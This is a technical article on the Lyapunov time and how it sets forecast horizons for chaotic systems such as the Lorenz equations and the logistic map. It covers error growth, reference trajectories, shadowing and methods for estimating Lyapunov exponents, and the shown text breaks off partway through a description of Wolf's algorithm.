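# The Lyapunov time as a horizon for judging forecasts of chaotic systems

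## Chaos, the Lyapunov exponent and the Lyapunov time

The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system is the time in which a very small difference between two of its states grows, on average, by a factor of e, about 2.72. It is named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who pioneered stability theory in the late nineteenth century. A chaotic system obeys exact rules, yet two copies that start almost alike drift apart until they are no more alike than two copies with unrelated starting states. A forecast starts from a slightly wrong estimate of the present state, so it will eventually diverge from what happens, however good its rules. Meteorologists, astronomers and people who train neural networks on chaotic data therefore use the Lyapunov time as a unit for how long a forecast can match events point by point.

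### States, attractors and the Lorenz equations

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a fixed rule. Its state is the full set of numbers the rule needs to determine what comes next. Two numbers are enough for a swinging pendulum, the bob's position and speed, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1993) points out in *The Essence of Chaos*. The weather models of that time needed about five million. Mathematicians picture a state as a point in phase space, which has one axis for each number, and the system's history as a curve through that space, called a trajectory. Because the rule is exact, only one trajectory passes through any point, so two trajectories can run very close together but never merge.

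The standard example of a chaotic system is thirty years older than that book. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, considered a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top, and reduced its motion to three variables:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X stands for the strength of the circulation, Y for the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and Z for how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, which are still the usual values. The parameter r measures the heating. The equations describe real convection poorly under such strong heating, a limitation Lorenz knew about and accepted.

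The system has three steady states: no motion at all, and a steady roll of fluid turning one way or the other. At r = 28 all three are unstable (the two rolls become unstable above r = 24.74). Lorenz's computed solution circled one of the rolls in slowly widening swings for about 1,650 steps, then began switching between the two, making a varying number of circuits around each in no repeating order, although nothing in the calculation is random.

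Wherever it starts, the system soon reaches the same thin, two-winged region of phase space and stays there. This region is an attractor, a bounded set of states that a system settles into and keeps moving through. An attractor can be a single point, where the system comes to rest, or a closed loop, where it repeats one oscillation for ever (Venturi, *Lyapunov exponents*, course notes), but the Lorenz attractor is neither. Lorenz calculated that any small blob of starting states loses volume at a constant rate, down to 0.00007 of its original volume in a typical circuit. The blob flattens into a sheet rather than shrinking to a point. The sheet lengthens in one direction, thins in another, and has to fold because the region is bounded. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, compare this to a baker kneading dough, and give the attractor a dimension of about 2.06, slightly more than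 a surface's 2.

### The rerun and the 1963 paper

Before he had these equations, Lorenz had already seen small differences grow. Around 1960 he was testing whether statistical forecasting methods could predict artificial weather generated by a drastically simplified, twelve-variable model of the atmosphere. He ran the model on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a desk-sized computer. Ellen Fetter and Margaret Hamilton did much of the programming for his work on that machine, and Quanta Magazine (2019) made their role widely known.

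Lorenz wanted a closer look at one stretch of simulated weather, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later, after two simulated months, the new numbers were nothing like the old ones. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube, then compared the two printouts line by line. They agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, and Lorenz recalled that the differences doubled about every four days until all resemblance vanished in the second month. The printout showed three decimals, but the computer had stored more. The American Physical Society gives the numbers as .506127 in memory and .506 on paper. An error of 0.000127 that doubles every four days reaches a size of about one after 52 days, which is consistent with his account.

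Lorenz wanted a simpler system with the same behaviour, and in 1961 he found one in his colleague Barry Saltzman's seven-equation model of convection, which had one solution that never settled down. Four of its seven variables soon became very small. Lorenz kept the other three, ran their equations on the computer the next morning and saw the same irregularity. He was partly lucky that Saltzman had set σ to 10, roughly the value for water. With 1.0, a natural choice for a meteorologist thinking of air, the three equations would have given periodic solutions.

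The 1963 paper uses the equations to illustrate a general argument. A trajectory that stays within bounds in a space of finitely many dimensions must, sooner or later, come back very close to a state it has already visited. If small differences stayed small, the system would from then on nearly repeat its own past, and go on doing so. A system that never falls into such a repetition must therefore be one in which small differences grow. (Lorenz learned from the paper's reviewer that mathematicians had got to much the same theorem around 1930, though they had not cared about irregular solutions for their own sake.)

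Because the atmosphere does not appear to repeat itself, Lorenz concluded that, for the weather, "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless we know the present exactly. He cautioned that this lack of periodicity is not a mathematical certainty, since nobody has observed the atmosphere forever, and that his argument does not determine whether "sufficiently distant" means a few days or a few centuries. He suggested estimating this time in a model by comparing pairs of computed solutions that start from nearly identical states. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average exponential rate at which such solutions diverge.

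### The largest Lyapunov exponent

The same paper contains a case that can be worked out by hand. Lorenz plotted the peak value of Z on each circuit against the next peak. The points fell almost exactly on a single curve with a sharp tip, which he idealised as a rule for numbers from 0 to 1. The rule doubles a number below one half and otherwise subtracts its double from 2. A tiny difference between two starting numbers therefore doubles at each step, growing by a factor of 2 to the power k after k steps, as long as it remains small. A circuit of the real attractor lasts about 0.7 time units, so if errors double once per circuit, they grow by a factor of e in about one time unit. Modern computations give 1.10 time units.

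In the full equations errors grow faster in some parts of the attractor than in others, and in places they shrink, so the exponent has to be an average. Start two copies of the system a distance δ apart and call their distance after a time t d(t). The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ → 0) (1/t) ln[d(t)/δ]

The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which the error has grown, divides it by the elapsed time t, and then takes two limits, first as the starting error δ goes to zero and then as t goes to infinity. The order matters because two states on a bounded attractor can never be further apart than the attractor is wide. If δ stayed fixed while t went to infinity, the logarithm would stop growing and the result could never be positive, even for a chaotic system. Taking δ to zero first keeps the error small throughout. As Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues stress in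 their review *Predictability*, λ therefore strictly describes infinitely small errors followed for infinitely long. Forecasters always work with finite errors over finite times.

The mathematician Valery Oseledets proved in 1968 that this limit exists. For a system with a single attractor that every trajectory explores in full, the limit is also the same for almost every starting state, so λ is a property of the system and not of any one forecast.

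A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each variable in its state, and the full set is its Lyapunov spectrum. The motion deforms a tiny sphere of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the average growth rate of one axis. For the Lorenz equations, *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, a web page of code and results, lists 0.90563, 0 and −14.57219. The positive exponent measures the stretching. The zero corresponds to the direction of travel, because a copy slightly ahead on the same trajectory neither gains nor loses ground on average. The large negative exponent reflects how quickly trajectories from outside fall onto the attractor. The three add up to −13.67, which matches the rate at which Lorenz calculated that volumes shrink. Almost any error has at least a slight component in the stretching direction, so the largest exponent soon governs its growth, and "the Lyapunov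 exponent" without qualification means that one.

A positive λ usually indicates chaos, provided the motion is bounded. Without that condition, exponential separation can occur in systems that are easy to forecast. Two bank accounts with slightly different deposits and the same compound interest separate exponentially, but both grow without limit, and the forecast for one stays accurate for the other to within the same small percentage. On an attractor, the range of possible values is limited, so the error grows until it is as large as the range. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, mention pathological systems that break the rule, but consider it safe for engineering purposes to treat a positive exponent and chaos as the same thing. The system comes to rest at a point if the largest exponent is negative and repeats a cycle if it is zero.

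### The Lyapunov time

The Lyapunov time is 1/λ. *Forecasting Chaotic Systems with Very Low Connectivity Reservoir Computers* (2019) gives λ = 0.9056 for the Lorenz system, which makes its Lyapunov time 1.104 time units.

A factor of e is convenient in formulas and awkward everywhere else, so many authors prefer the time in which an error doubles, or grows tenfold. The conversions are

doubling time = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.69/λ

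tenfold time = ln 10/λ ≈ 2.30/λ

For the Lorenz system, the doubling time is 0.77 time units and the tenfold time is 2.54. The tenfold time is how long it takes to lose one correct decimal digit of the starting values. Some programs compute the exponent with base-2 logarithms, which makes it 1.44 times as large. The inverse of that exponent is the doubling time, which can be mistaken for the Lyapunov time.

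Lyapunov times differ enormously between systems. For models of two chaotic electronic circuits, *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) gives 2.33 time units for Chua's circuit, and *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2021) gives 7.81 for a double-scroll circuit. For the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) gives about 5 million years. This figure represents a range of values, because measurements over any finite time vary. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) followed many possible futures of the planets for 5 billion years and found a distribution that peaks at 3.7 million years, with a mean of 4.3 million.

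| System | Lyapunov time | Doubling time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 1963 equations | 1.10 time units | 0.77 time units | *Forecasting Chaotic Systems with Very Low Connectivity Reservoir Computers* |
| Chua's circuit (model) | 2.33 time units | 1.62 time units | *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* |
| Double-scroll circuit (model) | 7.81 time units | 5.41 time units | *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* |
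| Lorenz's twelve-variable weather model | about 5.8 days | about 4 days | Lorenz's 1993 book, converted from the doubling time |
| Orbits of the inner planets | about 5 million years | about 3.5 million years | *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* |

The first three rows are not comparable with one another because each model has its own unit of time. Lorenz's unit, for instance, depends on the fluid and is four times as long in a layer twice as deep.

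The table includes the weather only as a toy model, and a single number for the real atmosphere would be misleading. Vannitsem (2017), in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, reviewed a series of increasingly complex atmospheric models and found that the growth of finite-size errors is generally complicated and far from the growth expected from the Lyapunov exponents.

The forecast horizon depends on the size of the initial error and the largest error the user will accept, as well as on the Lyapunov time.

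### Free-running forecasts and climatology

This amplification matters most when a forecast uses its own predictions as input. Magri and colleagues illustrate this with the echo state network, a neural network with fixed random internal connections in which training adjusts only the output layer. In what they call open loop, the network receives the true state at every step and predicts the next one. Errors can grow for only one step before new data replace the prediction, so even a mediocre model can look excellent. In closed loop, which produces a free-running forecast, the network receives no further data. Each prediction becomes the next input, so the error at each step carries into the next.

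Lorenz remarked in 1963 that someone who knew nothing of the equations could read the next peak of Z off his plotted curve, use that peak to read off the one after, and so on. Such a forecaster's errors would come from inexactness in the curve and in the first peak, and the doubling of errors from one peak to the next would amplify both.

The statistics of a chaotic system remain predictable at any range. Over a long run, every trajectory spends the same share of its time in each part of the attractor, so averages, spreads and frequencies are the same for every starting point. Magri and colleagues give the example of a fluid simulation run twice from the same initial conditions but on different numbers of processors. The flow at any given moment soon looks completely different in the two runs, but the statistics agree.

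This long-run distribution of states is the system's climatology. The term also refers to a forecast based only on that distribution, such as predicting the usual range of July temperatures for a July day two years from now. In the Lorenz system, reversing the signs of X and Y together leaves the three equations unchanged, so in the long run the fluid circulates in each direction half the time. The climatological forecast therefore gives even odds for each direction, and a forecaster who knows today's state to six decimal places can do no better a hundred time units ahead.

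## How the Lyapunov time sets a forecast horizon

A forecast's predictability horizon is the time its error takes to grow from the initial error, δ, to the tolerance, ε, which is the largest error the user will accept. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who introduced it in 1986 and apologised for having misled the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws.

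While an error is small, it grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) in a time t, so an initial error δ becomes δe^(λt). The forecast fails at the time T when this equals the tolerance:

δe^(λT) = ε

Dividing by δ and taking natural logarithms gives λT = ln(ε/δ), and therefore

T = (1/λ) ln(ε/δ)

The horizon is therefore ln(ε/δ) Lyapunov times, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the initial error. Reducing the initial error tenfold does not extend the horizon if the tolerance also becomes ten times stricter.

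The Lorenz equations have a Lyapunov time of 1.104 time units. If we measure errors as a fraction of the standard deviation of the system's long-run states, we can count a forecast as failed when its error passes ε = 0.4. With an initial error δ of 1%, the ratio ε/δ is 40 and its natural logarithm is 3.7, so the forecast lasts 3.7 Lyapunov times, or 4.1 time units, which is about six circuits of the attractor.

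| Initial error (share of the standard deviation) | ε/δ | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Horizon in time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| one millionth | 400,000 | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 35.9 | 39.7 |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times to the horizon, whether the initial error falls from 10% to 1% or from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁶. Similarly, doubling the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.7 Lyapunov times, which lengthens the horizon by half in the top row but makes little difference in the bottom row. The tolerance also has to stay well below the typical distance between two unrelated states, because errors stop growing exponentially as they approach that size.

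The formula gives a typical horizon, and individual forecasts can have shorter or longer ones. *Characterization of a periodically driven chaotic dynamical system* derives the formula but calls it "just a naive answer", because errors grow faster at some times than at others, which makes the horizon fluctuate. In systems with many scales of motion, the growth rate also depends on the size of the error, which can make the formula invalid. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, simulated errors with a randomly varying growth rate and found that the distribution of horizons is skewed, with a long tail of forecasts that stay accurate for unusually long. They therefore distinguish the time at which the average error crosses the tolerance from the average of the times at which individual forecasts cross it, since the two can differ.

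### Errors in the model

So far the forecaster has known the system's rules exactly. Boffetta, Celani and colleagues, in *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law*, call this predictability of the first kind, and use "second kind" for the case in which the rules are slightly wrong. They give the example of two copies of the Lorenz equations that start from the same state but differ slightly in the heating parameter r. At first the copies separate only because their equations differ. Once the gap is about as large as the error in r, chaotic growth takes over and widens it at the rate λ, so after a short delay a small error in the rules has much the same effect as a small error in the starting state.

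Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, works this out for models that learn from data and advance in steps of fixed length Δt. Let e(n) be the error after n steps, L the factor by which an existing error grows in one step, and η the new error the model adds at each step. Then

e(n+1) = L e(n) + η

After one step the error is L e(0) + η, after two it is L² e(0) + Lη + η, and so on. The initial error grows by a factor of L each time, and the one-step errors form a geometric series, which sums to

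e(n) = Lⁿ e(0) + η (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

Strictly this is an upper bound, since it supposes that every new error pushes the forecast further in the same wrong direction. In a chaotic system L is about e^(λΔt), which is greater than 1, so after many steps the "− 1" beside Lⁿ no longer matters. Setting e(n) equal to the tolerance then gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[ε/(δ + cη)], with c = 1/(L − 1)

An error of η at each step therefore has the same effect as an additional initial error of cη. For short steps, c is roughly the number of steps in a Lyapunov time. In the Lorenz system with steps of 0.01 time units, c is 110. If a model starts from the exact state and adds an error of one millionth at each step, its forecast lasts 8.2 Lyapunov times, compared with 12.9 for a perfect model whose starting state is wrong by one millionth.

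In a chaotic system, halving η, the error a model adds at each step, extends the forecast horizon by at most 0.7 Lyapunov times. In a system where errors neither grow nor shrink (L = 1), the new errors add up, and halving η doubles the horizon. Where errors shrink (L < 1), the total never exceeds η/(1 − L), so the forecast never fails if that bound is below the tolerance.

Gross puts typical one-step errors of trained models between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁷, which gives horizons from nearly zero to about ten Lyapunov times. But a small one-step error does not guarantee a long horizon. Gross also trained a purely linear model, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the last 150, on the Halvorsen equations, another chaotic system with three variables. Its one-step error was about 10⁻⁷, for which the formula gives a horizon of more than ten Lyapunov times, but its actual horizon was close to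 zero. The model continued the smooth curve as a sum of regular oscillations and could not represent the nonlinear rule that produces the curve. The recursion gives a fair estimate of the horizon only if the one-step error stays small after the forecast leaves the states the model was trained on.

### Random disturbances

Even a perfect model with perfect initial data has a finite horizon if the system itself is subject to random disturbances. In any real circuit, laser or layer of fluid, the heat and friction that make the system lose energy also jostle it. Suppose these disturbances have strength s, meaning that on their own they would displace the state by about s√t in a time t. The average squared error v then changes at the rate

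dv/dt = 2λv + s²

The first term is the growth of the error already present, doubled because v is a square, and the second is what the disturbances add. The meteorologist C. E. Leith proposed an equation of this form for weather forecasts in 1978, and Bach and colleagues give its general solution. If the forecast starts from the exact state, so that v is zero at the beginning, the solution is

v(t) = s² (e^(2λt) − 1)/(2λ)

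For short times this is close to s²t, the spread of a random walk. Later the exponential takes over. If there is also an initial error δ, setting v equal to ε² gives, to a good approximation,

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[ε/√(δ² + s²/2λ)]

Better measurement reduces δ but not s. If the Lorenz system undergoes disturbances of 0.1% of a standard deviation per unit of time (s = 0.001), an initial error of 0.1% gives a horizon of 5.8 Lyapunov times, slightly less than the 6.0 in the table. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold, to one millionth, would add 6.9 Lyapunov times in an undisturbed system but adds only 0.5 here. Even with perfect data, the horizon is only 6.3 Lyapunov times.

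In *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?*, Khovanov (2026) started 1,000 copies of the Lorenz system from one exactly known state, gave each its own weak random noise, and watched them spread over the whole attractor. The copies stayed bunched together until they reached the region where the flow divides between the two wings, where they separated more abruptly than the formula suggests. Khovanov found that the Lyapunov time gives the right order of magnitude for when the copies separate, though the exact moment depends on the starting state.

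### How long a reference trajectory stays true

To score a forecast, we need a reference trajectory, a sequence of states treated as truth. No one can write down a general solution to the Lorenz equations, so the usual reference is a computer solution, which is itself a free-running forecast with errors of its own. Most programs use double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so the last row of the table applies to the reference as well. It departs from the exact solution after about 36 Lyapunov times, or 40 time units. This is an overestimate, because the computer rounds at every step and not just at the start. If each step of 0.01 time units adds an error of 10⁻¹⁶, the recursion gives 31 Lyapunov times.

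The solver usually sets an earlier limit. A program that solves differential equations moves forward in small steps, and each step adds a small error on top of any rounding error. Liao (2009), in *On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations*, ran the Lorenz equations from one starting state with a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver at different step sizes. He treated two runs as separated once their curves moved in opposite directions and differed by more than 5%. Runs with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 separated from a run with still smaller steps after about 13.7, 24.5 and 32.6 time units, respectively.

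These figures fit the horizon formula quite well. Cutting the step tenfold reduces the accumulated error of a fourth-order solver by a factor of about 10,000, which should extend the horizon by 10.2 time units. The first cut added 10.8 units, and the second added only 8.1, probably because rounding error had become significant.

Cruder solvers do worse. Khovanov solved the equations with 1,000 equally valid second-order schemes, all with steps of 0.001. The solutions looked the same for about 12.7 time units, or 11.5 Lyapunov times, and then scattered over the attractor. If one of these runs were used as the reference, even the exact solution would be judged a failed forecast soon after that point.

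A learned model can also learn the numerical artifacts of the solver that produced its training data, and so agree with the reference for reasons unrelated to the system. In earlier work, Khovanov scored a trained reservoir computer (the family of networks that includes the echo state network) against 1,000 noisy runs from the same state. The network's horizon varied widely from run to run, and the single noise-free reference normally used in such tests overstated its average skill. He concludes that tests should report horizons as distributions, but acknowledges that the evidence so far is thin, covering two chaotic systems and one kind of network.

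A measured reference cannot drift away from the system, because each measurement is made afresh, but every measurement carries observation error. If that error is 5% of a standard deviation, a perfect forecast will appear to be wrong by about 5%, so the tolerance has to be well above that. The starting state normally comes from the same instrument, and an initial error of 5% limits the horizon to 2.1 Lyapunov times.

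### Buying a longer reference with more digits

A computed reference can be made as long as anyone is willing to pay for. Liao calls the time at which two careful computations part the critical predictable time, and he measured how it depends on precision. With an error Δx in the starting value of the first Lorenz variable, he found

T ≈ −2.5 log₁₀(Δx)

in time units, or 2.5 units per correct digit. The formula predicts 2.54. Rounding has nearly the same price: computing with K digits gave about 2.51K − 4.26 time units for K between 18 and 40. Liao then kept 800 digits and used a solver of order 400, which took more than 19 days of computer time and gave a reliable solution up to 1,200 time units.

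Later simulations have gone much further. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reached 10,000 time units, by its own estimate about 500 times as far as an ordinary double-precision solver. Hristov, Hristova and colleagues extended this to 11,000 time units, nearly 10,000 Lyapunov times, in *On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories* (2021). They used 4,566 digits of precision and a solver of order 5,240, and the run took almost ten days on 256 processor cores. They checked the result with a second run at even higher precision.

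They planned the run with the relation T = 2.55K − 81. The slope is again the time gained per digit. Most of the 81 comes from their strict tolerance, because they required 30 correct digits at the end, which correspond to about 76 time units.

Such a solution is exact for the equations, but it describes no real fluid. Liao points out that a forecast of 1,200 time units needs a starting state accurate to 480 decimal places, far more precision than quantum physics allows for any physical quantity. He calls this the precision paradox of chaos.

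Angelidis and colleagues tested the same formula on the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at every step. Errors double at each step on average, so the map's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 and each decimal digit of precision extends the horizon by about 3.3 steps. For a tolerance of 0.01 and 500 digits, the formula predicts a horizon of 1,654 steps, and the measured horizon was 1,656. With 4,500 digits, the predicted horizon was 14,942 steps and the measured one was 14,950.

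The logistic map is one of the few chaotic systems with an explicit solution, which gives the state after any number of steps without computing the ones in between:

x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x(0))

Errors still grow with this formula, because the computer has to round the angle arcsin √x(0), and the factor 2ⁿ doubles that rounding error n times. The measured horizon was almost the same (1,659 steps with 500 digits), and the calculation took far longer.

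A computer can calculate a logistic-map orbit accurately by using a simpler rule, the tent map, which is the doubling rule that Lorenz used to idealise the peaks of Z. If the starting number is a fraction, each step changes only the numerator, so the computer can follow the tent-map orbit in whole numbers without rounding. A fixed formula then converts each tent-map value into a logistic-map value. The conversion introduces a small rounding error that never feeds into the next step. In a test over 10,000 steps at ten-digit precision, the error stayed below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

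Angelidis and colleagues propose these orbits as a gold standard for comparing neural networks that forecast chaos. The method is limited by its reliance on an exact correspondence between two particular maps, which the Lorenz equations lack. It is also limited because an orbit that starts from a fraction eventually repeats. If the starting value has seven decimal places, the orbit repeats after 31,250 steps.

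### Shadowing

A computed trajectory that has diverged from the exact solution may still be useful, because it may stay close to another exact solution with a slightly different starting state. Mathematicians call this nearby solution a shadow.

The tent map shows why shadows can exist. It doubles a tiny shift in the starting value at every step, so a rounding error at step 50 has the same effect at that step as a starting shift 2⁵⁰ times smaller. Later errors correspond to even smaller shifts. Together, the shifts add up to no more than about one rounding error, so an exact orbit that starts that close to the original can stay close to the computed one.

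The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi proved in 1987. It shows that a computed orbit of the logistic map has an exact orbit within 10⁻⁸ of it for ten million steps. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, checked this on a modern computer and reported an error above 10⁻⁸ in fewer than 100 steps. The two findings are compatible if they measured the distance from the exact orbit with the same starting value, because the theorem is about a neighbouring exact orbit. The distance they measured would then double at each step and should pass 10⁻⁸ after about 27 steps in double precision.

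How long a shadow lasts depends on the system. In a hyperbolic system, one in which every point of the attractor has the same fixed numbers of stretching and shrinking directions, shadows last forever. Few real systems are hyperbolic. The Lorenz attractor comes close, but it contains a motionless state where the condition fails. In most other systems shadows last for a limited time, and Khovanov notes that they fail much sooner where the number of stretching directions changes from place to place. *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*, a study of gravitating bodies, calls the point at which a shadow ends a "glitch".

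It is also unclear whether the shadow is a typical solution. The Lorenz equations have exact solutions that nobody would ever observe, such as the two unstable steady rolls. *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (2020) warns that a shadow may be unphysical in this sense even when it looks as irregular as a typical solution. The study of gravitating bodies treats this as less of a problem because, if atypical shadows were common, computed solutions would often be atypical too, which seems unlikely.

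A shadow is a true trajectory of the system that stays close to the computed reference trajectory, which is reassuring for long-run statistics. It doesn't help with point-by-point comparison, because the forecaster receives the computed starting state rather than the shadow's, and the small difference between them grows like any other initial error.

### The rule of two or three Lyapunov times

Angelidis and colleagues report a convention that no meaningful prediction is possible beyond two or three Lyapunov times. According to the horizon formula, this is true only for certain ratios of tolerance to initial error. The ratio is e², about 7.4, for two Lyapunov times and e³, about 20, for three. With a tolerance of 0.4 standard deviations, the initial error would have to be 5.4% of a standard deviation for two Lyapunov times or 2.0% for three. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, it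 would have to be 14% or 5%.

The convention is therefore a fair rule of thumb for someone who measures a system to within a few per cent. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, give a stricter version, in which two neighbouring trajectories stay close for roughly one Lyapunov time. They consider a forecaster who has no equations, but searches past records for a moment when the system was in nearly the same state and predicts that it will do what it did then. The initial error is the distance to the best match, which can be large if the record is short. With a tolerance of 0.4, a horizon of one Lyapunov time corresponds to an initial error of 15%.

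The rule is wrong as a general limit. The 500-digit logistic orbit stayed within tolerance for 1,656 steps, or about 1,150 Lyapunov times. Machine-learning models often start from simulated data that are exact to many digits, but their forecasts can still fail after about three Lyapunov times because the models make a small error at each step. For example, in the Lorenz system with steps of 0.01, suppose a model starts from the exact state but makes an error of 0.018% of a standard deviation at each step. Its forecast error reaches the tolerance of 0.4 after three Lyapunov times, even though the model would look excellent in any one-step test.

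## Estimating the Lyapunov exponent

The horizon formula needs a value for λ, which nobody can derive analytically for most systems. Researchers who know the equations can estimate λ by simulation. If they have only measurements, they have to estimate it from moments when the system came back close to an earlier state, or from a model trained on the data. Estimates from data depend on more choices and are less reliable, and any error in λ affects every horizon and score that uses it.

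### With known equations

Magri and colleagues describe a method based directly on the definition of λ. It involves running the system until it settles onto its attractor, copying the state, shifting the copy by a small random amount (typically between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³), and running both. The logarithm of the distance between them, plotted against time, rises along a jagged line, then levels off once the distance is about as large as the attractor. The slope of the rising part is λ.

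For the Lorenz system they averaged ten such runs and got 0.929, nearly 3% above the accepted value of 0.906. A likely reason is that the rising part is short. A gap of 10⁻⁹ reaches full size after about 21 Lyapunov times, or some 33 circuits of the attractor, which is a small sample because errors grow much faster in some places than in others.

Around 1980 Giancarlo Benettin and his colleagues, and independently Ippei Shimada and Tomomasa Nagashima, removed this limit by shrinking the gap again and again:

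1. Start two copies of the system a tiny distance d₀ apart.
2. Run both for a short time h and measure the new distance d₁.
3. Record ln(d₁/d₀).
4. Move the second copy back towards the first, along the line that joins them, until they are d₀ apart again.
5. Repeat n times, add up the recorded logarithms and divide by the total time nh.

The gap stays too small to saturate, so the average can cover as many circuits as computing time allows. Because step 4 changes the gap's length but not its direction, the gap turns toward the direction of fastest growth, and the average converges to the largest exponent.

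In *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985) describe a more exact version, in which the second copy obeys the linearised equations, which govern an infinitely small gap. Such a gap can't saturate, and it needs rescaling only because its length would eventually exceed the largest number the computer can store. They rescale about once per orbit and note that the exact frequency doesn't matter.

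The same procedure gives the whole spectrum if it follows several gaps at once, initially at right angles to each other. Otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth and become indistinguishable, so the program corrects their directions at each rescaling. It keeps the direction of the first gap, removes from the second any part along the first, removes from the third any part along the first two, and so on. This is called Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation. The length of the first gap grows at the rate λ₁, and the area spanned by the first two grows at the rate λ₁ + λ₂, so subtracting λ₁ gives λ₂.

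The spectrum also shows when the run is long enough. A system that evolves continuously and never comes to rest must have one exponent equal to zero, so Wolf and colleagues run the program until its estimate of that exponent is a few orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest positive one. For the Rössler system, a chaotic system of three equations, about 100 orbits were enough to estimate each exponent to within a few per cent. Magri and colleagues applied this method to the Lorenz system and obtained 0.905 for the largest exponent and 0.00009 for the one that should be zero.

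### The logistic map by hand

The logistic map is simple enough that its Lyapunov exponent, λ, can be calculated on paper. The slope of its rule, 4x(1 − x), is 4 − 8x, so one step multiplies a tiny error by |4 − 8x|, and λ is the long-run average of ln|4 − 8x|.

Starting from x = 0.2, the first six states are 0.2, 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822 and 0.585, and their factors are 2.4, 1.12, 3.37, 1.69, 2.58 and 0.68. The last factor is below 1 because 0.585 lies near the middle of the range, where the curve is almost flat, so the error shrinks at that step. The logarithms of the six factors average 0.549.

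To find the long-run average, write x as sin²θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles the angle, and an angle that passes 90 degrees folds back into the range. This is the tent map again, and over a long run it spreads the angles evenly. The growth factor becomes

|4 − 8x| = 4|1 − 2 sin²θ| = 4|cos 2θ|

The average of ln|cos 2θ| over evenly spread angles is a standard integral and equals −ln 2. The exponent is therefore

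λ = ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

This exact value makes the map a useful test for any estimation method.

Averaging the growth factor at each point works here because an error in a one-variable system can point in only one direction. In the Lorenz system, an error's growth depends on its direction as well as its position. Wolf and colleagues plotted the direction of fastest growth over several hundred orbits and found that it could differ between visits to the same region. They call it dangerous to estimate λ by averaging local growth rates.

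### Rebuilding the state from one measurement

Measurements often cover only one of the system's variables, such as the temperature at one point in a fluid. A single photograph of a pendulum shows where the bob is but not which way it is moving, whereas two photographs taken a moment apart show both. Delay embedding extends this idea. It represents the state at time t by m values of the measured variable, each a delay τ after the one before:

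[x(t), x(t + τ), …, x(t + (m − 1)τ)]

Floris Takens showed that if m is large enough, these vectors trace out a smoothly distorted copy of the original attractor. The distortion changes the distance between two nearby states only by a bounded factor, which has no effect on the average growth rate over a long time. The copy therefore has the same positive exponents as the original.

The theorem guarantees that seven values are enough for the Lorenz system, but Wolf and colleagues found three sufficient when they used X alone. With two values, parts of the attractor's wings overlap. States that are far apart then look like neighbours and separate almost at once, which adds a large false contribution to λ. Using too many values makes true neighbours harder to find, because noise spreads into every added dimension.

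*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (Almomani and Ajjarapu, 2026), a survey of more than 165 publications, describes the usual ways to choose m and τ. For m, analysts count false neighbours, which are pairs of points that look close with m values but are far apart when one more value is added. They raise m until the share of false neighbours falls below 5 or 10%. For τ, they look for a delay that makes values separated by it nearly independent. They choose the delay where the autocorrelation first reaches zero or where the mutual information (a measure that also captures nonlinear dependence) has its first minimum. With a much shorter delay, all m values are nearly equal and the reconstructed attractor collapses towards a line.

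Some of the electricity-demand studies in the survey instead chose the m that gave the smallest λ, on the grounds that the least chaotic reconstruction is the easiest to forecast. That may be sensible for building a predictor, but it biases the estimate of λ downwards and so makes the horizons too long.

### Following neighbours through a record

When a chaotic system returns close to a state it visited earlier, the stretches of data after the two visits are like two runs from slightly different starting states. The methods of Wolf, Rosenstein and Kantz all measure how fast such stretches separate.

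Wolf's algorithm imitates the rescaling method:

1. Take the first reconstructed state and find its nearest neighbour in the record, at a distance L.
2. Follow both for a short time and measure their new distance L′.
3. Replace the neighbour with another recorded state that is closer to the main trajectory and lies in nearly the same direction from it. If there is no good candidate, keep the old neighbour.
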